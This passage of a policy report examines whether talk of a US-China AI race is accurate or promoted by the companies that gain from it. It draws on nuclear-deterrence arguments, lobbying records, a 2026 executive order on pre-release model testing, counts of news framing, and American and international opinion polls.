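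Narayanan and Kapoor set military AI aside. James Fearon, who studies war, fills this gap in their argument with *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI probably would not let any country conquer a nuclear power. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told Rodriguez that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, it could give one state an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate its adversaries.

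Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war by letting a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, a country that size would have needed a powerful ally. So even if AGI made one country enormously richer, that wealth would not enable it to march into a nuclear-armed rival's capital. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

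To escape this, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks a first strike would involve too many steps that nobody could rehearse. Suppose the target has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To raise that to 99 percent, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.99 percent per launcher. AGI might well raise these probabilities, but it could not easily show a president that they were accurate.

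The defender can also respond by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, choosing between plans by tossing a coin, or keeping missile submarines in lakes such as Superior or Baikal, where no enemy can hunt them. The effects of a cyberattack on its communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons. Even perfect missile defence would not be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities.

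This is a convincing case against easy domination, and it does not depend on AI spreading slowly, because Fearon means it to cover superintelligence too. It is less reassuring about safety. A world where states hide nuclear devices in each other's ports would be far more frightening than today's, and Fearon concedes that efforts to restore deterrence could bring their own dangers. The countermeasures also take time, which a state might not have if its rival's AI improved very quickly. Karl Mueller of RAND notes in the same collection that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could start a war.

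Fearon thinks AGI could have some military uses. Better targeting might help a country seize marginal territory, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Overall, he guesses that AGI would favour defenders, since attackers must cross open ground. He worries more about terrorists who could use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons, and about small groups running propaganda campaigns that destroy trust within a country. The United States and China have a common interest in keeping terrorists from making these weapons, although AGI's civilian uses would make it very hard to control.

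In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) likewise expects AGI to add to the existing security landscape the way earlier non-kinetic technologies did.

### Is the transformation only postponed?

One criticism of *AI as Normal Technology* is that it predicts the same outcome as the views it disputes, only later. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting something very like AGI within a few decades, able to replace people in much of what they do. If that is what he expects, "normal" is the wrong word for the technology he describes.

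This view has some merit. Narayanan compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and agrees that in one sense AGI is already here, because today's models could transform the economy once everyone had adapted to them. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title for their essay "AI as Normal Technology".

But for relations between great powers, the speed of change matters most. In the bargaining example from the discussion of preventive war, a state attacked because its chance of winning was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Spread evenly over 30 years, the same fall is 0.01 a year, which the rising state could offset with concessions. Slow change also gives the follower time to copy the leader, and voters time to object. People who expect much faster change have no reason to be reassured by this. In May, the Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) said in *Import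 AI 458* that an unprecedented class of technology could arrive within two years.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a spectacular breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. That is consistent, since the thesis is about AI's effects and not its capabilities, but it rules out most of the evidence people usually argue over. Evidence about growth and adoption could still count against it. The thesis would be seriously weakened if hospitals, banks and courts handed important decisions to AI within a year or two without reorganising, or if national productivity began to grow several times faster than it did after electrification. A country that pulled far ahead economically because it had the best model, despite poor digital infrastructure and few trained workers, would count against Ding as well.

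They also predict, more narrowly, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more here because Fearon admits he isn't sure what anyone could do about an AGI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders.

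## The view that the race with China is a story promoted by those who gain from it

People who see AI as a normal technology think politicians exaggerate what a lead in AI would bring. Other critics argue that American technology companies spread much of the talk of a race with China, and that this talk helped them win government contracts and resist regulation.

### From a warning to an accusation

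In 2018 the researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that both an AI race and mere talk of one could be dangerous. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, repeated the warning and added that a race, real or imagined, makes developers less likely to take precautions or cooperate. But it accepted that an AI race already existed in practice. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, found that talk of a race came most loudly from that industry and the American defence establishment.

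In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh made the much bolder claim that the story of a race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he saw only a race to AGI among mostly American companies. In 2026 he, Liu, Snell and Hashim published *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on how the industry has used the narrative. Transformer published a companion article that sets out much of the evidence.

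The argument contains four separate claims:

1. American companies did much to spread the race narrative.
2. It helped them get what they wanted from the government.
3. It misdescribes what China is doing.
4. It could make itself true by pushing China into a race.

Even a complete record of the lobbying would leave open whether the race is real, because lobbying records show what companies said and asked for, not what China's leaders want.

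### What companies told officials

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. Transformer, citing The New Yorker, reports that one official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. The episode is damaging because Altman was making a factual claim about China, and some eight years later Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China that they still saw no sign of such a major project.

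Companies could exaggerate China's ambition in AI, but American alarm about it had a real basis. In the same year, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind their Chinese competitors. The law professor Gilad Abiri reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing also contained an answer to any proposal to break up Facebook: American technology companies were a "key asset for America", and a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones. The notes show that he had prepared the China argument as a defence of his company. They have little bearing on a race to AGI, which was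 not the subject of the hearing.

Companies that sell to the armed forces used the argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI and the software company Palantir both won large contracts. Transformer doesn't show that their warnings caused the increase. A Pentagon already worried about China would have had its own reasons to spend more.

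The argument's link to a particular policy is clearer in California. In 2024 the state considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill, warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm invests in AI companies, so it had a stake in the outcome.

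OpenAI's March 2025 suggestions to the White House for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and, by Transformer's count, in every policy proposal. OpenAI gave competition with China as its reason for proposing that the US build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. The copyright request is the most revealing, because OpenAI would benefit from it whatever China did. The argument could still be right, since Chinese developers could gain an advantage if they trained on material that American companies had to pay for or leave out.

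Other companies used similar language to support their own requests. Google called for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Anthropic endorsed American "dominance" and wanted fewer barriers to adopting AI, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful model quickly. Abiri includes all of them in his account of the case for deregulation, although Anthropic was partly asking for more oversight.

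Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Arbel and Tokson recount that one industry leader called the ban important in the race against China, and that advertisements said America couldn't let China get the upper hand. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran its own advertisements about the race, and its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that you can get anything done in Washington by attaching the word "China" to it. That is an exaggeration, since Congress did not enact the ban.

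### What senators heard and what deregulation would buy

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for the same argument in six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, grouping statements from 15 hours of testimony by theme. Industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are advancing the nation's values by building it. She calls the last belief "AI nationalism". For example, William Dally of Nvidia urged senators to balance security concerns against preserving the American lead, and Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values.

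Leach shows that companies and senators said similar things, but not that the senators got their ideas from the companies. American politicians would have been suspicious of the Chinese Communist Party without OpenAI. She gives examples without counting them, so it is hard to tell how often China came up. She also writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but according to the affiliations in her list, only nine of the 21 witnesses worked for technology companies.

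Her best observation is that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that regulation could stall it. But the race narrative can reconcile these claims, because if many countries are developing AI, it might be impossible to stop worldwide and still easy to stall in one of them.

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether deregulation would help anyone win it. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would. This belief rests on three assumptions: a faster country gains a lasting lead, regulation slows a country down a great deal, and the lead brings more security than the missing safeguards would have. He doubts all three. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months.

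If rivals can catch up within a year, saving a few weeks by skipping a safety test gains very little, even in a real race. This is a better argument against deregulation than the claim that the race is fictional. The main exception is an intelligence explosion, in which a few weeks might matter enormously, but someone who expects one also has the most reason to want the safety test.

### The executive order of May and June 2026

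The release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview persuaded many officials that the government needed to see powerful models before the public did. They drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated their support, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, some of whom were already travelling to the ceremony when he called it off. He said he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

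Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, persuaded the White House to halt Trump's AI order. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk wrote that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Sacks's role is therefore better established than theirs.

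Most of the arguments that reporters attribute to Sacks were not about China. According to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which retells a Washington Post account, he argued that companies would feel forced to take part, that the reviews could delay even small updates, and that a future president could use the system more harshly. The draft stated that it created no licensing requirement, and officials replied that it did not cover small updates. Some officials cited competition with China in arguing for the order.

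Trump may have had other reasons too. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that he "just hates regulation". There were also disputes about why the Treasury would have a leading role. The China argument may have persuaded him, or it may only have been the easiest explanation to give reporters. The episode is good evidence that a few people with money in AI could reach him within hours, but much weaker evidence that the race narrative changed his mind.

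In early June Trump privately signed a softer order, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before its release. A CNBC reporter quoted in Ehsan's *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (2026) called it "scaled back". The headline of Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) makes the change sound much larger. Both descriptions are fair, because the order asks for less than the May draft did but more than the administration had asked for before. Opponents of the May draft got a delay and a shorter review but didn't prevent government testing.

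*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that by September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety, but Trump refused because he saw AI as a contest with China. He and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. Trump could now use the race narrative against the companies, whatever they had done to spread it. Zuckerberg then drafted a voluntary AI accord for Trump, having reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

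### Does a motive make a claim false?

When a company profits from a claim, that is a reason to give its word less weight, but not to believe the opposite.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China is racing to AGI, and then hears an AI company say that it is. If the company would say this whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 30 percent. If the company would say it 90 percent of the time when it was true and 60 percent of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39 percent. If the statement came instead from someone with nothing to gain, who would say it 50 percent of the time when it was true and 10 percent of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise to about 68 percent.

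The estimate does not fall in any of these cases. It would fall only if the company were more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true. That could happen if companies talked about China mainly when they had no better argument, but nobody has shown that they do.

Motives help explain how a weak claim could become widely accepted. If a hundred officials believe in the race because they all heard about it from the same few companies, their agreement is hardly stronger evidence than one person's opinion. So the critics are right to ask where the claim came from, as long as they then look for better evidence about China.

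Nvidia and Anthropic take opposite sides in the dispute over chip sales to China, and each describes the race in a way that closely fits its business. This supports the claim that the narrative is useful to them, but their disagreement makes it misleading to speak of one campaign by "Silicon Valley".

### Sincere believers and costly policies

Transformer acknowledges that some people who promote the race narrative sincerely believe it. Axios reporters found President Biden's senior officials unusually blunt about China in background conversations, where they said that every move was meant to stop it from getting ahead in AI. Officials who had invented the threat for the public would have had less reason to stress it when speaking anonymously, though they still knew they were talking to reporters. Jason Matheny, who helped develop the chip controls, had earlier studied threats to human survival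 at Oxford, so he had reasons to fear advanced AI that were unrelated to selling it.

Supporting a policy is better evidence of a company's sincerity than a speech if the policy costs that company money. Anthropic's defenders can point to its support for export controls, but Anthropic gives up little by supporting them. The controls reduce sales for Nvidia, which calls them "misguided", and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

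Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for the May order is somewhat better evidence, because early reviews could have delayed their own products. But both were already limiting access to their models most capable of hacking, so a review before general release would have changed their plans less than those of a company that wanted to release everything at once. Their support for a slowdown in September is harder to explain by profit, unless they expected the slowdown to hurt their competitors more.

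### Who funds the critics

The critics also have funders and employers. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. Hashim, who co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, is Transformer's editor.

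Open Philanthropy has also paid for some of the work that the article criticises. It funded RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which the article lists among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race to AGI. It also gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The foundation has therefore supported both the promoters of the narrative and their critics, which would be strange if funders simply bought opinions. More likely, it supported people who were worried about advanced AI, and they came to disagree about China.

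Other critics have ties of their own. Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge project that opposes the arms-race framing, was DeepMind's first global head of policy, and Abiri teaches at Peking University. On the industry's side, Leading the Future, a political fund that the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched in 2025, raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that would help China overtake America. These interests don't settle who is right about China.

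### How much of the story is false

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the United States and China are rivals in AI and will remain so for now. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having. But these critics reject the stronger claim that both countries are racing to AGI and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. They argue that China's plans put far more weight on using AI throughout the economy than on reaching AGI.

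*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of the story of a race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This is plausible for superintelligence but not for competition in general, since Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies. Abiri writes that Chinese regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules for generative AI in 2023, and that the final rules may give Chinese companies an advantage over Western ones. So China too has a version of the argument that rivalry is a reason to regulate less.

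The word "fiction" is therefore too strong. It fits Altman's claim about a secret Manhattan Project, but not the competition over chips, exports and military technology. Critics who apply it to the whole rivalry are easy to dismiss, because anyone can point to a Chinese document about leading the world in AI.

### A prophecy that could fulfil itself

Even a false story could cause a real race. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", meaning a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the essay collection from Harding's project, similarly argues that the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

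The two-state game from the discussion of superintelligence shows how rhetoric alone could lead a state to race. When racing carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, each state does best to hold back if it thinks the other is at least 39 percent likely to do the same. Suppose Beijing puts that chance at 50 percent, then reads an American plan whose first line announces a race for global dominance. If its estimate falls to 30 percent, it will start to race, even though only its belief about Washington has changed. At a 2 percent risk, the rhetoric would make no difference, because both states would race anyway.

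There is some evidence for the first steps of this process. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at one of the meetings said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one person's remark, but it describes how American rhetoric could fulfill the prophecy by weakening the Chinese officials and researchers who might have restrained their own side.

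It is much harder to show that American rhetoric has changed Chinese policy. China might put more effort into AGI because of what American officials say, because export controls have convinced it that it can't rely on foreign technology, or because AI has become more useful. The strongest evidence for a self-fulfilling prophecy would be internal Chinese documents citing American talk of a race as a reason to pursue AGI, but outsiders rarely see such documents.

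The prophecy could also undermine the critics' own advice, since they recommend cooperation partly because China isn't racing to AGI. If American rhetoric did provoke China into racing, the United States would face a real competitor, and pointing out that the race began as a fiction would no longer help.

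## What news coverage, the public and experts say when measured

News coverage and polls both suggest that the race narrative is weaker outside Washington than inside it. If companies and politicians have spread the narrative as widely as their critics think, it should show in news coverage and in what people believe. Researchers have looked for it by counting phrases in millions of articles, and pollsters have asked Americans to weigh a lead over China against caution.

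### Counting the race in the news, 2012 to 2020

The best-known counts come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For "Mainframes", a 2020 paper, its analysts searched more than 4,000 articles from the news agency Reuters and two specialist American publications, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, for a "competition" frame, which presents AI development as a race between governments or companies. They also recorded what each writer used the frame for. Most used it to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to argue for a change or criticised the frame itself. The Americans who most often used it to argue for a change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Pentagon. This fits the critics' account of who promotes the narrative, although three outlets are a narrow sample.

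Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Contending Frames*. They searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They counted an article as using the competition frame if it mentioned AI within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik" or "rivalry". They used similar searches to identify three other frames: killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush.

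| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

In 2020 the competition frame appeared about as often as the other three frames together. Its share of AI articles had peaked in 2015, when the killer robots frame was almost as common, and then fell and levelled off. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that general news outlets converged on the competition frame after specialist outlets adopted it. The evidence is weak, since only 1.3 percent of AI articles used the frame in 2020. Many of the rest were financial reports, advertisements or articles that mentioned AI only in passing.

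Imbrie and colleagues read a sample of 250 articles and found six in which the search had probably missed a frame. At that rate, it would have missed about 2,900 articles in total, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. The search also counted phrases regardless of the writer's view, so an essay arguing that AI is not an arms race would count as using the arms race frame.

A bigger problem is that much of the competition mentioned had nothing to do with China. PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, supplied 509 of the 1,702 uses, or 30 percent. A company's claim that its software would help customers beat their rivals could count the same as a senator's warning about Beijing. The database also lacked The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, which probably covered the geopolitical rivalry more closely. The counts therefore track trends reasonably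 well but are a poor measure of how much Americans read about a race with China.

### Coverage since ChatGPT

More recent studies use language models or statistics to sort articles by meaning. They show what else was in the news, but they do not repeat CSET's count.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to identify the moral of 8,924 stories about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Morals about risk, greed and bias were more common in the North American stories than in those from elsewhere, and morals about progress and competitiveness were less common. This is only modest evidence that the race narrative did not dominate American news. One would expect a dominant race narrative to produce more morals about competitiveness, but a story about a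 dangerous Chinese rival might well yield a moral about risk.

About 33 percent of North American journalists' AI stories were negative in tone, compared with 41 percent of their other stories. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to five.

Coverage also differs with an outlet's politics. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, classified the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37 percent covered economic or environmental harms, 31 percent misuse by malicious people, and 20 percent failures and limitations of AI systems. When covering failures and limitations, right-wing outlets tended to stress extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets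 stressed chatbots with weak safeguards. This is surprising because those who later dismissed fears of extinction and loss of control were mostly Republicans. However, Allaham and colleagues give examples of this difference without counting them, and only about 6 percent of the American articles came from outlets rated as fully right-wing.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined 371,312 newspaper articles published from 2018 to June 2024, 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and 57 interviews with people who work in AI. A program sorted words into topics by the contexts they appeared in, and one topic grouped "US-China" with "geopolitical", "rising" and "tightening". Anthis and colleagues identified three main debates, about how to build AI, whether it is a tool or more like a coworker, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. Rivalry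 with China was not among them. The interviewees were mostly managers, data scientists and researchers, so the result may reflect discussions in AI workplaces more than those in Congress.

Anthis and colleagues also explain how a warning can backfire. When someone says that superintelligence is coming and governments must therefore regulate it, the call for regulation drops out as the message spreads, and investors hear only that superintelligence is coming. Sam Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants development stopped, with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

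All of these samples end before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so they can't be used to test Columbia Journalism Review's impression that much of the press treated that release as a geopolitical event.

### What Americans want from the race

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Forty-three percent thought it extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Among people aged 65 and over, 56 percent gave one of the top two answers, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

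In an Associated Press-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly.

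The public's wish for a slower pace dates back to at least 2023. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported on a poll of 1,001 people that year, in which 72 percent wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. In a May 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent thought AI was advancing too fast and 2 percent too slowly. The polls asked different questions, so they can't show a precise trend, but three years of talk about a race do not seem to have made many people want faster development.

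Some pollsters have made people choose between caution and speed. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters preferred a careful approach that would manage potential risks to the United States, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. That wording makes caution easy to choose, because it does not mention a downside to caution. Change Research's pollsters did mention one in April 2026, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters still preferred stricter rules, even if these might lose America its lead.

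CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 adults, most of whom thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Respondents also generally preferred to slow development down, though very few wanted to stop it completely. The United States could do both if it had a large enough lead or if China slowed down too. However, only 12 percent of Pew's respondents thought America was ahead, and America's New Majority Project, which polls on political issues, found that 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI.

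### How the question changes the answer

America's New Majority Project also asked the same people one question twice, before and after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The second time, 33 percent preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. The project calls this a 14 percent increase, presumably meaning percentage points, which would make the initial share 19 percent.

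Mentioning China therefore persuaded about one person in seven, without giving them any new facts about what AI can do. A campaigner who quotes the first figure and a politician who quotes the second would both report the poll correctly. But two thirds of people did not choose the fastest development, even immediately after thinking about Chinese leadership.

Polls differ even more on who is winning. When Pew asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, 36 percent of Americans said China, three times as many as said the United States. Another 18 percent rated them about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. But a survey of over 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First found that just over half of Americans regarded their own country as the dominant AI superpower, according to *People around the world see a winner on AI*.

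The two surveys used different samples, so wording cannot explain the whole gap. Wording probably explains some of it, because half of Pew's respondents chose an answer that named neither country. "Dominant" may also make people think of Google and OpenAI, while "advanced" may make them think of Chinese factories and robots. The United States had the most capable models in 2026, so on that measure only about one in eight of Pew's respondents were right.

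Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) describes a survey by Gallup and Schmidt's think tank, SCSP, in which only 15 percent of Americans were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years. Semafor contrasts this with 1965, when nearly half of Americans thought their country was ahead of the Soviet Union in space. But it is easier to judge who is ahead today than to be confident about who will lead in ten years, so the comparison is weak evidence that national confidence has fallen.

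### Superintelligence and AI in war

Majorities also oppose a rush to superintelligence, though advocates of limits on AI sponsored most of the polls showing this. The Future of Life Institute commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. Roussel and colleagues report the institute's finding that 64 percent thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated this, but that poll dates from 2023 and found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. A person could believe that and still want America to build superintelligence before China does.

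The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned a poll of 1,118 Americans in September 2023. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63 percent wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The pollsters tried five versions of the argument that it would be better for America to have superintelligence than for China to have it, and most respondents rejected each version.

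The 2023 and 2025 figures are almost the same, even though actively preventing a technology is a much stronger policy than waiting until it is safe. Many respondents were probably expressing general distrust of superintelligence, with no particular law in mind. The figures are good evidence that Americans do not want a reckless race, but weaker evidence that they would support a permanent ban.

Polls about AI and war mostly concern how armies should fight. In August 2025, Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 4,446 adults for Reuters (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). According to the Reuters story printed in BusinessWorld, 48 percent thought the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, 24 percent would allow it and 28 percent were not sure. These answers do not show whether people fear that competition over AI could start a war.

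### Opinion in Europe and China

America's allies are less convinced that it leads in AI. In Public First's survey, people in France, Britain, Canada and eight other countries saw China as the leader, while majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam chose the United States. If American politicians hope that a lead in AI will attract allies, these perceptions matter as well as the quality of the models.

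*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studied public opinion in seven countries using a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random. Researchers can then see which features affect people's choices, and the method makes it harder for people to ask for everything at once. On average, people preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for safety appeared in all seven countries. The support for international rules is encouraging for people who want a treaty, but respondents were choosing between hypothetical policies and did not have to worry about a rival breaking the rules.

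There is much less evidence from China. The public relations firm Edelman surveyed 5,000 people in China, Brazil, the United States, Britain and Germany. According to Semafor's *Trust in AI higher for China, Brazil residents than for Americans* (2025), Chinese and Brazilian respondents were much more open to using AI than respondents in the other three countries. Yet 79 percent of Chinese respondents felt that generative AI was being forced on them, compared with 59 percent of Americans. These results don't show whether people in China want their government to race the United States, since a person might welcome AI at work without caring which country leads. People in an authoritarian state may also be reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes.

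### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in 2023. They received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15 percent of those they contacted. The respondents' predicted dates for future AI are now outdated because they gave them before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. But the survey still shows how much a question's wording affects even experts' answers.

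Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and together they gave this an even chance of happening by 2047. Others estimated when it would be possible to fully automate every occupation, and they gave that an even chance by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should have been close because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Any single date quoted as what researchers expect therefore depends on which question they were asked.

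The answers about disaster varied less. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Roussel and colleagues note that the typical estimate for extinction itself is about 5 percent, and that in an older survey the estimate for a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. The 15 percent in their model is not the answer to any survey question.

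The low response rate also matters, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Suppose 45 percent of those who replied gave disaster at least a 10 percent chance, but only 20 percent of the others would have. The figure for the whole field would then be 0.15 × 45 + 0.85 × 20, or about 24 percent. That would still be a remarkable share of researchers to think this about their own field.

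Interviews by Anthis and colleagues help explain why experts' forecasts are so unstable. In 2023, an AI policy specialist told them he was having trouble "thinking beyond the weekend". Most interviewees who discussed the ethics of AI stressed its benefits or its risks, but not both. Anthis found the interviewees through LinkedIn events, so they do not represent the field, but their answers suggest that many professionals rely on a general attitude to AI when they can't predict its course.

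The views of international relations scholars are harder to measure. Hatz's review covers published work on the nuclear analogy, so it leaves out scholars who have not written about the subject, whom a survey would include. Scholars who think AI hardly matters to war have little reason to write about it, so the published literature probably overstates how much the profession thinks AI matters to war.

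### Where politicians stand apart

Republicans and Democrats in Congress both describe AI as a race. Abiri quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who said at a hearing in May 2025 that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, who said "we want to win against China". President Biden used similar language in his farewell address that January, though he also warned that AI without safeguards could create new threats.

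Voters are more divided by party than politicians are over how important it is for America to lead in AI. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it extremely or very important, so Democratic politicians who talk about beating China are further from their own voters than Republican politicians are. On the pace of development, Republican leaders disagree with many of their voters. President Trump refuses to slow AI down, yet about half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought it was developing too fast, as did two thirds in YouGov's late May poll.

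Politicians and the public disagree mostly about priorities. Few Americans want China to win, but most put human control of AI first, while Trump treats the competition as a reason not to slow down. Many AI researchers also differ from politicians in seeing a serious chance of disaster whichever country leads. Scholars of international relations mostly reject the term "arms race", which one House Republican used without qualification at a hearing.

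Politicians may have good reasons to differ from the public. They receive intelligence about China that the public does not see, and poll respondents who rank safety above keeping the lead do not have to face the consequences of that choice. Electoral incentives may also contribute. Older Americans vote more than younger ones and are more than twice as likely to think American leadership in AI is very important, so talk of winning the race may be more popular with voters than with the public as a whole.

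## How talk about frontier AI developers has changed since 2015

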